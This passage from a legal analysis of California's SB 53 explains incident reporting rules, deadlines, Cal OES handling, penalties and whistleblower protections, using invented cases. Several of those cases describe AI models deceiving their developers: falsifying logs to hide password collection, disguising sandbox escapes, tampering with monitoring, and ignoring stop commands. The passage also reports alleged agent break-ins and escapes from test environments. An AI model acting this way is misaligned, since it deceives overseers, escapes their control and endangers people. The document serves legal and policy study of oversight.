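The deception clause has the most conditions. It applies only if a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

**Deceptive techniques.** A false statement isn't necessarily deceptive, since a model that wrongly tells an engineer that a security check passed may have misread the result. The case for deception is much stronger if the model's working notes include a plan to hide a failed check. Open disobedience does not appear to be enough. A model that breaks out of its test environment through a software flaw and leaves a complete record of what it did may have defeated a control without deceiving anyone. If the model disguised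 its attack as normal network traffic, however, the state could argue that the disguise was itself a deceptive technique.

Lies to users, customers or strangers count only if they are also a way of deceiving the developer. A model that tricks a bank's staff into turning off the bank's monitoring has not subverted its developer's controls, but it may have done so if it hides its activity from the developer's monitoring system.

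**To subvert controls or monitoring.** The wording describes the purpose of the deception, so an unsuccessful attempt may be enough. Including failed attempts would be useful because developers are much more likely to discover them than successful ones.

**Outside an evaluation.** The definition excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". Developers build tests that tempt models to deceive them, and the Legislature presumably did not want a report each time a model did so in such a test. But if a model tampers with the system monitoring a test of how well it writes software, the exclusion does not seem to apply, because the developer designed the test to measure programming, not deception. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a test of hacking ability, where the developer has invited the model to defeat some security controls but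 not to deceive the people running the test.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is probably the hardest element to apply, because the act doesn't identify a baseline. Increased compared with what?

One possible baseline is the developer's latest risk assessment. If that assessment already assumed that the model would sometimes conceal what it was doing, another example might not increase the estimated risk, so a developer that expected deception would have less to report than one that was surprised by it. Another possible baseline is an otherwise identical model that does not deceive its developer. Almost any serious deception by a highly capable model would then increase the risk, and the question would be whether the increase was "material". The second baseline seems more sensible because it doesn't reward a developer for a pessimistic assessment.

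The model's abilities also matter. Evading the developer's control is on the list of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, so a deceptive model will often satisfy that part of the definition. But the risk is catastrophic only if the evasion could foreseeably help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause property damage above $1 billion. A model that hides a shortcut in a spreadsheet probably does not meet this requirement, but one that can carry out cyberattacks by itself, and that falsifies its activity logs while collecting passwords, plausibly does.

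### Eight invented cases

Each case below involves a frontier model, and the table includes only the facts given. "Uncertain" means both the developer and the state would have a reasonable argument.

| Case | Closest clause | What decides it | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a model's weights. The developer finds out the next day, and nobody has come to harm. | Weights | No death or bodily injury | No |
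| A user tricks a chatbot into giving advice on poisoning a relative, who dies. | Catastrophic harm | One death, and no foreseeable risk of mass casualties | No |
| An unsupervised model attacks a power grid, and 80 hospital patients die. | Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths from a single cyberattack without human oversight | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable |
| An unsupervised model releases self-spreading malware. Engineers stop it after $200 million in damage, but it could have done several billion. | Catastrophic harm | Whether the harm must itself exceed $1 billion | Uncertain, probably no |
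| A model gives expert-level help with nerve gas, and the attack kills 12 people instead of hundreds. | Catastrophic harm | Whether more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury | Uncertain, probably no |
| A model directing warehouse robots ignores an order to stop, and a robot breaks a worker's arm. Staff cut the power two minutes later. | Loss of control | Whether a brief loss of control counts | Uncertain, probably yes |
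| During ordinary internal use, a model with strong hacking skills falsifies its logs to hide from its developer that it is collecting passwords. | Deception | Whether this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain, probably yes |
| The same model does the same thing in a test designed to tempt it into deceiving its developer. | Deception | The exclusion for evaluations | No |

The warehouse accident is probably reportable and the $200 million malware attack probably isn't, because the amount of harm required depends on the clause. A loss of control is reportable if it causes even one broken arm, but property damage alone can make an event reportable only under the clause on catastrophic harm.

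Some of the answers can change as events develop. If someone uses the stolen weights eight months later and a person dies as a result, the theft becomes a critical safety incident at that point. The malware case could also change if the victims' later damage estimates exceed $1 billion.

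## When must a report be made, to whom, and what must it say?

Section 22757.13(c) of the act sets a 15-day deadline for the report to Cal OES and a 24-hour deadline for alerting an appropriate authority if the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury".

Both periods start when the developer makes the relevant discovery, not when the event occurs. If a model injures someone on 1 June and the developer first learns of it on 20 August, the report is due on 4 September. SB 53 sets no deadline based on the date of the event, so a developer that discovers an incident two years after it happened still has 15 days to report it.

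The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be days after it discovers the incident. The danger must be to people, so if a model's cyberattack is destroying billions of dollars' worth of data but threatens nobody's life or health, only the 15-day deadline applies.

### The 24-hour alert need not go to Cal OES

Legal summaries often misstate these requirements. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* lists both the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines under reports to Cal OES. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* does the same and counts the 15 days from the incident instead of its discovery. HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) correctly directs the 24-hour notice to public safety authorities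 but wrongly limits incident reporting to large developers.

The authority must be "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and the act gives law enforcement and public safety agencies with jurisdiction as examples. That would probably be the police for a planned attack and the fire department for a chemical leak. It does not have to be a California agency. If the people in danger are in Texas, calling the police there would make more sense than calling a California agency.

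Cal OES is a public safety agency, so it might sometimes be an appropriate authority. But a developer that relied on this would be taking a risk, because the Assembly committee doubted how well the agency could respond to an emergency.

The sentence ends with "and as required by law", which is hard to interpret. The phrase may mean that the developer must also follow any other law on whom to notify. It probably doesn't limit the duty to cases where another law already requires disclosure, since the 24-hour rule would then add almost nothing.

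### What does "discovering" mean?

SB 53 doesn't define when a developer has discovered an incident. Evidence may arrive in pieces over several weeks, and a developer could date its discovery from the first alert, from the day it knew the facts that make up the incident, or from the day its lawyers concluded that those facts met the definition of a critical safety incident.

The most sensible date to start counting toward the reporting deadline is the day the developer knew the facts, even if no one had yet determined that they met the act's definition of a critical safety incident. The first alert seems too early, because the developer then knows only that something may be wrong. Waiting for the lawyers' conclusion seems too late, because a company could postpone its deadline by postponing the legal review.

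SB 53 leaves unclear how sure a developer must be that an incident has occurred before the reporting clock starts. New York's law also starts the clock when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). SB 1047 had similar wording, but SB 53 does not, so a developer could argue that a well-founded suspicion is not yet a discovery.

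Who in the company knows also matters. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. It is less clear what a court would do if a support agent knew about an injury, an engineer knew about a malfunction, and neither had told the other.

A developer that doesn't look for incidents will discover fewer of them, and the reporting section has no rule about what a developer should have discovered. The framework requirement partly fills this gap for large frontier developers, whose frameworks must cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A large developer that ignored its own alarms could therefore breach its framework even if it never "discovered" an incident.

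### Does the 24-hour alert replace the 15-day report?

The 15-day duty begins "Subject to paragraph (2)", and paragraph (2) contains the 24-hour rule. Some readers take this to mean that the 24-hour deadline replaces the 15-day one in an emergency. A summary on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, describes the reporting window as "shortened to 24 hours". The synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) similarly states that developers report within 15 days "unless" there is an imminent threat, in which case they report to law enforcement within 24 hours.

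The case for requiring both notices is stronger. "Subject to" gives paragraph (2) priority where the two paragraphs conflict, but a developer can comply with both by phoning the police and writing to Cal OES the following week. The two notices also have different recipients and purposes. The same committee's July analysis gave the example of a developer that had to give both notices.

Letting an alert to the police replace the report to Cal OES could also leave the most urgent incidents out of the state's annual summary. The summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, according to the codified text on the legal database Counsel Stack, and SB 53 doesn't require the police to pass an alert on to Cal OES. A cautious developer would therefore make both the alert and the report.

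### Dangers that start neither clock

The 24-hour rule applies only if "a critical safety incident" poses the danger, so the event must already meet that definition.

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and emails the developer a threat to use them against a hospital that night. People may die within hours, but nobody has been harmed yet, so there is no critical safety incident and neither reporting deadline starts to run. If the attack injures a patient and the thief then threatens a second hospital, both deadlines start to run once the developer knows. The 24-hour report can therefore warn of further injuries, but usually not of the first, except when a model deceives its developer, because that clause requires no injury.

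LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies have no duty to tell Cal OES about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Pho reported that the attack on Hugging Face triggered neither reporting deadline because SB 53 did not cover it.

California has stricter reporting rules for hazardous chemicals. *CA Health & Safety Code Section 25510* requires a business that handles them to immediately report "any release or threatened release" to a local agency and to Cal OES. Cal OES has no right to similar early warnings about AI models. SB 53 does not prevent a developer from voluntarily calling the police.

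### What a report must contain

Cal OES's reporting form must include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

Suppose a model that runs cranes at a customer's port ignores a command to stop, and a worker is hurt. A report of about 40 words would arguably be enough:

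> Date: 1 March 2027. Reason: loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily injury. Description: the model ignored a command to stop a crane at a customer's port, and the crane crushed a worker's hand. Internal use: no.

This report omits the model's name, why the model ignored the command, how many other customers use it, and whether the developer has fixed the problem. By contrast, reports under the EU's code of practice for AI developers should include the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, according to the Future of Life Institute. The phrase "short and plain statement" also appears in the US federal rules for starting a lawsuit, where it means enough to tell the other side what the case is about.

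The second item is the most demanding because the developer has to explain how the event meets each part of a definition with many unsettled terms. The fourth can also be difficult. Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025) points out that the act doesn't define "internal use". For example, an incident might occur while an outside laboratory is testing an unreleased model. The act's definition of "deploy" excludes that kind of access, but the testing isn't necessarily internal use.

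The four items are a minimum, so Cal OES can add questions to its form, but it is less clear that a developer would break the law by leaving them blank.

### Amended and voluntary reports

A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", but it doesn't have to, and there is no deadline if it does. The state may therefore be left with an account that the developer knows is wrong. The act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but makes an exception for those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably cover an honest mistake in a first report, even if the developer never corrected it.

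The act encourages reporting of critical safety incidents involving models below the compute threshold. Read literally, this makes no sense, because the act defines a critical safety incident as one involving a frontier model, which must be above the threshold. The Legislature presumably meant events that would qualify if the model had been trained with enough computing power. The act does not similarly encourage reporting of near misses, even those involving frontier models.

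### A worked example

The port accident shows how the deadlines could run, assuming that the crane model is a frontier model and that ignoring the command counts as loss of control. The example follows California's general rule for counting days, which leaves out the first day.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | 15-day report | 24-hour alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | Software alerts an engineer that the model ignored a command to stop. The engineer logs a suspected fault. | Probably not running | Not running |
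| Wednesday 3 March | The port tells the developer's support desk that a crane crushed a worker's hand on Monday. Nobody connects the two events. | Arguably running | Not running |
| Tuesday 9 March, 2 p.m. | An investigator compares the records and finds that the ignored command led to the injury. | Running at the latest from now, due 24 March | Not running |
| Tuesday 9 March, 5 p.m. | The team realises that the same model is moving cranes at two other ports and may ignore commands there too. | Running | Starts, due by 5 p.m. on 10 March |
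| Wednesday 10 March, 11 a.m. | The developer phones the police at both ports and switches the model off. | Running | Done |
| Friday 19 March | The developer reports to Cal OES. | Done, if discovery was on 9 March | Done |
| Wednesday 14 April | The developer finds the cause, a faulty update, and learns that the accident also bruised a second worker. | May amend, no deadline | Done |

The report filed on 19 March is five days early if discovery means connecting the facts. It is one day late if the reporting period began when the support desk heard about the injury, and three days late if the period began with the first alert. The developer could have avoided a dispute over the deadline by filing a short report by 16 March and amending it in April.

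Suppose instead that the developer had switched the model off at 5:30 p.m. on 9 March, half an hour after it recognised the danger. The safer course would still be to call the police, because the act has no exception for dangers the developer has already removed. The developer could argue, though, that there was no longer anything to alert the police about.

If the second worker had been hurt at a different port, the developer should probably treat that as a new incident. It would then have to file a separate report with its own 15-day deadline, whereas amending the first report is optional.

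### What developers say they will do

OpenAI published its framework for complying with SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says it may learn of incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is, and the company analyses whether it must report the incident externally. If so, it will gather information from the investigation and repair work and report "within the required deadlines". The framework doesn't specify how many days OpenAI has or when it considers an incident discovered. If staff waited to find the root cause before deciding whether a report was required, they could miss the 15-day deadline.

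The Future of Life Institute nevertheless lists OpenAI as having no written requirement to notify any external body, based on the company's answer to a survey. That appears to conflict with OpenAI's framework. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six days after OpenAI published the framework, so the survey answer may predate it.

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the framework's February 2026 version, staff first decide whether an "AI Event" is a critical safety incident under California law, a "Serious AI Incident", or both. The company then notifies an "AI Incident Commander", assembles a team of experts, and reports to the authorities by the legal deadlines.

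xAI, the developer of Grok, stated in its December 2025 framework that the document complied with SB 53 (xAI (2025) used the act's formal name). In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) adds a source of information that its competitors lack, which is monitoring public comments on X. It also promises to send the authorities "a copy of the incident report" when the law requires one. If that means the company's own internal report, Cal OES could receive much more than the four required items.

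Meta and Google are less specific. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the company's new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April. In the framework, Meta commits to "reporting critical incidents as appropriate" but doesn't name a recipient or a deadline. Meta also says it would promptly update a model's published safety report if a major incident materially changed its view of the risk.

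Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to reporting incidents in general terms but doesn't mention Cal OES, critical safety incidents or any deadline. Google may have a more detailed internal procedure. The framework states an aim, but not a commitment, to share information with governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Such a warning could come before anyone was hurt, which is earlier than SB 53 usually requires a report.

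## What does Cal OES do with a report, and what will the public see?

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), a unit of Cal OES, runs the online portal for SB 53 reports. According to Cal OES, both frontier developers and members of the public can use the portal and can submit confidentially. It accepts reports of critical safety incidents and the summaries that large frontier developers must send about catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

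Cal-CSIC mainly defends computer networks. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August 2026, describes it as the state's hub for sharing threat intelligence, coordinating the response to cyber incidents and assessing risks to critical infrastructure. State law also requires it to have a Cyber Incident Response Team, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The Governor of California (2026) lists an expanded role for Cal-CSIC among the state's recent steps against cyber threats, and Newsom announced an AI cyber defence programme within it on the day of the hearing.

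Cal-CSIC is therefore well placed to understand a report that a model broke into a power company's network. It is less obviously prepared for a report that a model helped someone make nerve gas or deceived its developer. Cal OES does have some AI expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the November report by Ziosi and others on putting SB 53 into practice, now works there.

No public source gives the number of people who handle SB 53 reports. The Governor's 2026–27 budget proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for Cal OES as a whole, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), but most of the money is for special programmes and grants.

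### Review and triage

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers. It says only that Cal OES "may review" reports from the public.

The act doesn't define "review". The reporting section sets no deadline for it and doesn't require Cal OES to reach a finding or reply to the developer. The section also doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand answers to follow-up questions. The California State Assembly committee wrote that the reporting system would ensure serious events "are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The section provides for tracking, but it leaves Cal OES to decide whether and how to address an event.

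In the invented port accident from the previous section, a model ignored a command to stop a crane, and the crane crushed a worker's hand. Once the developer reports the accident, somebody at Cal OES has to read the report. Cal OES could then ask why the model ignored the command and whether other ports use the model, but the developer could probably decline to answer without breaching SB 53's reporting section.

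It makes sense for review of public reports to be optional, because anyone can use the portal and many people might use it to complain about a chatbot's bad advice. But an outsider will sometimes know about an incident first. The port knows that a worker is hurt and that the crane didn't stop, perhaps before anyone at the developer connects the two. If Cal OES reads the port's report and phones the developer, the call may give the developer the facts that start its 15-day reporting period. If nobody reads the report, the state may have to wait for the developer to work out what happened.

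Cal OES has not published criteria for deciding which reports are urgent. At the August hearing, more than seven months after the reporting duty took effect, Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director of homeland security, said Cal-CSIC was still "establishing standard operating procedures" (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He said the procedures were meant to give the state clear response options and involve the right agencies. Snow also said Cal-CSIC had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations after the summer's AI break-ins and had scheduled more briefings. In November, Ziosi and co-authors still listed how to triage AI incident information among the choices facing California.

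### How many reports has Cal OES received?

The number of reports Cal OES has received is not public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, asked Snow at the hearing whether Cal OES had "gotten any reports into the portal". Snow replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and on sharing information, and that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold". Bauer-Kahan moved on to whether the thresholds were adequate, and Snow never gave a number or said that there had been none.

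The answer suggests that the portal had received few or no reports, because Snow immediately began discussing incidents that did not qualify. Snow had also told the committees that the state knew about the summer's incidents because companies had disclosed them publicly and voluntarily, not because they had to report them. But Cal OES might have received a report about something else and preferred not to discuss it. Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

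In November the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. That figure covers incidents the state knew about from any source, so it doesn't show how many developers had filed a report.

### Who else in government may see a report?

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The act doesn't require them to do so, although CalMatters (2025) said reports "will be shared" with legislators and Newsom.

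Before forwarding a report, the two offices must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but the act doesn't require them to reach any particular decision. They could reasonably send different versions to different readers. For example, if a report describes an unfixed security flaw in a laboratory's network, the FBI might get the full text and legislators a version without the technical details. CalMatters also expected some redaction.

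In the port case, the obvious state agency to receive the report is Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency. Snow said that Cal-CSIC is in direct contact with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, so federal recipients would be easy to reach.

The list of recipients leaves out local governments, other states, foreign governments and private companies. Suppose Cal OES learns from a report that a model has found a way into a common type of water pump controller. Water districts would most need to know, but they are not state agencies. Snow said California has more than 1,300 of them. The act doesn't specify whether the list is exclusive. Even if it is, it probably restricts only the report itself, so Cal-CSIC could still warn the districts about the controller without naming the developer or passing on what it wrote. Such warnings are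 a normal part of Cal-CSIC's work.

### What can a journalist or an affected company get?

SB 53 does not require anyone to publish an individual incident report, or to notify the people and companies that an incident harmed.

SB 53 also exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request copies of records held by state and local agencies. If a journalist asks for all of a particular developer's reports, Cal OES can refuse. The exemption has no expiry date and applies however strong the public interest in a report is. It covers reports from the public as well as from developers.

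The exemption removes the public's right to demand a report, but it doesn't forbid Cal OES from releasing one. Cal OES seems unlikely to do so because it has invited people to submit reports confidentially.

A journalist may still learn about an incident from the developer, as several developers disclosed incidents in 2026, or from employees or the affected company. This exemption doesn't cover Cal OES's operating procedures, because they are not incident reports, though another exemption might. A copy of a report sent to the FBI would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions for trade secrets and some law enforcement records. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a forum summary, slightly overstates the exemption by describing the reports as outside "FOIA-type laws" in general, because California can exempt them only from its own public records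 laws.

The exemption may also fail to cover reports that developers didn't have to make. It applies to "a report of a critical safety incident", and Cal OES has decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell below that threshold. A journalist who asked for whatever OpenAI had given the agency about the attack could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. Cal OES could still refuse under the Public Records Act's general exemption, but it would have to show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the interest in disclosure. Developers might want a firmer promise of confidentiality before reporting a near miss.

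SB 53 gives an affected company no more access to a report than it gives a journalist. If a port worker were injured and the developer traced the accident to a faulty update of its model, the port would know about the injury but would have no right to learn what the developer found. Other ports that use the model would have no right to a direct warning. The 24-hour alert goes to an authority such as the police, which then decides whom to tell.

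Victims may not know that an incident has happened. Snow told the hearing that businesses harmed in the summer's incidents "had no idea that this was happening". SB 53 did not require Anthropic to notify the three organisations whose systems its models entered, but Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at the company, said it had done so.

Other laws fill part of this gap. California's data breach law requires businesses to tell residents when an intruder takes certain kinds of personal information about them, and a contract between the developer and its customer may also require notice. A company that sues the developer can ask a court to order the release of relevant documents. The public-records exemption probably wouldn't prevent that, because it covers only requests to government agencies.

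### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report.

The public will probably be able to read Cal OES's report to the Legislature. SB 53 doesn't require the agency to post it online, but the public-records exemption doesn't cover it. Cal OES also already keeps a public list, *Reports to the Legislature*, which includes earlier reports on Cal-CSIC's spending and on cybersecurity in schools.

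The date of the first report is less clear. "Beginning January 1, 2027" could mean that the report is due that day, or only that the yearly duty starts then. Cal OES listed Cal-CSIC's report on the 2023–24 fiscal year, which ended in June 2024, among its reports for 2025, so a delay of some months would not be unusual. The list included no SB 53 report as of 23 August 2026, but the duty had not yet begun. Cal OES does not appear to have announced a publication date or format since then.

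Cal OES includes an incident in its annual report only after reviewing it. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2026 and reports it on the last permitted day, 4 January 2027. If Cal OES completes its first annual report on 1 January, the incident can't appear until the second, a year later. If only a member of the public has reported an incident, Cal OES doesn't have to include it unless it chooses to review the incident.

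**Can a report about so few companies be anonymous?** Leaving out the developer's name may not be enough. Here are three ways in which Cal OES could describe the port accident, if it were the only incident of the year:

- Cal OES reviewed one critical safety incident.
- Cal OES reviewed one incident, in which loss of control of a model caused bodily injury.
- A model directing cranes at a port ignored a command to stop after a faulty update, and a crane crushed a worker's hand.

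The first protects the developer fairly well but is almost useless. The second gives legislators the type of incident but not its cause. The third could help other developers avoid the same mistake, but anyone who had read about the accident in a local newspaper could identify the port, and then probably the developer.

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, one of the examples California's working group drew on, can more easily conceal who filed a report. It receives tens of thousands of reports a year, so a description of one pilot's mistake could fit many flights. But only a handful of companies are likely to have trained a frontier model. If all but one of them have said publicly that they reported nothing, even a published total of one report identifies the company that filed it.

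Aggregation would hide more if there were several incidents. Cal OES could count types of harm in one table and causes in another, so that readers couldn't match a harm to its cause. It could also combine several years or give ranges instead of exact numbers. These methods would hide little about a single incident, and the act sets no minimum number of incidents below which Cal OES may withhold the details.

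Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The rule for sending individual reports to other agencies is less strict and requires Cal OES only to consider such risks. Cal OES may therefore have to omit exactly how a model escaped its controls, which may be what other developers most need to know.

The first annual report could show no incidents, but the public couldn't tell why from the count alone. There may have been nothing reportable in 2026, or developers may have failed to discover incidents, decided that the definition didn't apply, or broken the law by not reporting them.

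It would also seem inconsistent with Snow's own testimony, which described systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breaking into real businesses. Cal OES could make the report more useful by adding figures that the act doesn't require, such as the number of reports it received, how many came from the public, how many it didn't review, and how many described events that didn't meet the definition. If developers had voluntarily sent 20 near misses and none qualified, legislators would learn something about the definition. The reporting section doesn't forbid such additions, as long as they stay within the limits on sensitive information.

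Counts from different years may not be comparable either. In November, the state recommended expanding incident reporting, and a wider definition would raise the total even if models were no more dangerous.

### The confidential summaries of internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, even if nothing has gone wrong. The default is every three months, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing. The act doesn't require Cal OES to approve the choice.

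For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to write code for its next one. The developer's assessment could cover whether the model might sabotage that code or copy its weights to an outside server, and how likely monitoring would be to catch it. The state would get a summary of the conclusions even if the model had done nothing wrong.

| | Incident report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|
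| Who must send it | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
| What prompts it | A critical safety incident | The calendar |
| Must Cal OES review it? | Yes, if it comes from a developer | The act doesn't say so |
| Who else may receive it | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | The act names nobody |
| Does it feed into the annual report? | Yes, once Cal OES has reviewed the incident | No |
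| Can the public request a copy? | No | No |

It is surprising that Cal OES has no express duty to review the summaries, since in a year without reportable incidents they may be the state's best source of information on how developers use their strongest models. Snow said the summaries would help Cal-CSIC identify "risk patterns which threat actors may seek to exploit", so the agency evidently plans to read them. That purpose is narrower than it could be, because it concerns only what outsiders might do with a model, and much of the risk from internal use comes from the model itself.

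The rules on secrecy are also tighter for the summaries. The Legislature's digest of the bill, in the copy from the law firm Sidley, describes a way to submit them "confidentially", a word it doesn't use for incident reports. According to the text on Counsel Stack, Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" so that only staff with a specific need to know can access "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". This rule appears in the subsection on summaries, but its wording is broad enough to cover reports of incidents that happened during internal use. This may be one reason why the reporting form has to include a question about internal use.

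The public therefore can't check whether Cal OES receives the summaries or whether they are informative. A developer that kept to the default schedule from January 2026 would have sent about three summaries by early December. Cal OES has not said publicly how many it has received, or from whom. At the hearing, Snow said only that the agency "can receive" them.

The act sets no minimum content for a summary, so one developer might send ten pages and another a paragraph. Even a short summary could help Cal OES judge a later incident report. For example, the act gives no baseline for deciding whether a model's deception of its developer has materially increased catastrophic risk, and a summary could supply one. If the developer's last summary put the chance of such deception close to zero, the company would struggle to argue that a real case had not materially increased the risk.

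## What happens if a developer does not report?

A large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to enforce the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them if they fail to do so.

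The penalty clause, section 22757.15, also applies to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, or break their own framework. A late report probably counts as a violation too, because the clause covers a failure to report "as required". The California Legislature did not explain how to measure a violation's severity. A court would presumably consider how dangerous the incident was, how long the developer stayed silent, and whether it meant to hide anything.

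The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. Company A, the invented developer with $8 billion in annual revenue, takes in that much in a little over an hour. A developer with annual revenue just over $500 million takes in that much in about 18 hours.

Penalties can add up, though, because each unreported incident is presumably a separate violation and one incident can involve several violations. For example, OpenAI promises in its framework to report on time, so a missed deadline would arguably violate both the reporting duty and the framework, which would raise the maximum penalty to $2 million. But the act does not add a penalty for each day a report is late.

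### Smaller developers have a duty without a fine

Company B is a hypothetical developer with $30 million in revenue and one frontier model. If it hides an incident, the Attorney General cannot claim the $1 million penalty.

The Attorney General might be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law instead. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and breaching another statute can make a practice unlawful. LawAI expects the state to use it to enforce California's AB 2013, which requires disclosures about AI training data but has no enforcement provision.

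SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, which supports using the Unfair Competition Law against Company B too. Company B could respond that the Legislature wrote a penalty clause and chose to leave small developers like itself out of it. Even if the state won, the penalty would be at most $2,500 per violation, so an order to file the missing report might matter more.

### How would the state find out?

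In the earlier example, a model falsifies its logs to hide from its developer that it is collecting passwords, which is probably reportable under the deception clause. Suppose an engineer on the monitoring team discovers this, managers decide not to report it, and nobody outside the company has noticed anything.

If a developer does not report an incident, the state is most likely to learn of it from an engineer at the company. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from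 a catastrophic risk.

Neither Cal OES nor journalists are on that list. But covered employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the Attorney General may forward their reports to other state agencies.

If the developer fires the engineer, the engineer only has to show that the disclosure contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that relief. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

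Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. They must give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. In the password case, this could bring the incident to the board's attention even though the managers wanted to hide it.

The engineer may still hesitate. The company breaks the reporting rule only after the 15 days have passed, and its lawyers might have filed a confidential report without telling the monitoring team. The engineer may also doubt that the deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Few people would want to argue this in court, even though the act requires only reasonable cause and an honest, sensible mistake would not remove the protection.

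Suppose instead that a programmer on another team had found the falsified logs. The programmer is not a covered employee, but section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees generally when they tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection. Contractors and outside testers are in a weaker position, because the act defines a covered employee as "an employee" and does not mention them.

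**Victims and the public** can report to the state only what they can see, but they may notice an attack before the developer does. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the company says it learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

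However, a victim may not know that an AI model was responsible, or whose model it was. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a site for sharing code, in May and June 2026. RubyGems could see unwanted packages arriving, but that alone would not reveal which company's model had sent them.

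Reports from outsiders are almost useless for an event that stays inside the company. For example, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Customers and other businesses would not necessarily have noticed.

The ban on false statements also makes a cover-up riskier, though somebody still has to expose it. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Saying nothing about the password incident might not break this rule. But if the developer wrote in its next transparency report, or in a summary of internal-use risk for Cal OES, that its monitoring had never caught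 a model deceiving it, the statement would be false, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not protect managers who knew the truth.

The Attorney General can also issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for information. Subpoenas are useful once the state has a reason to investigate, but a developer that successfully hides an incident doesn't give it one.

### Did late amendments weaken the whistleblower protections?

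The San Francisco Public Press investigated the September 2025 amendments and concluded in its headline that SB 53 had "created the illusion of whistleblower protections".

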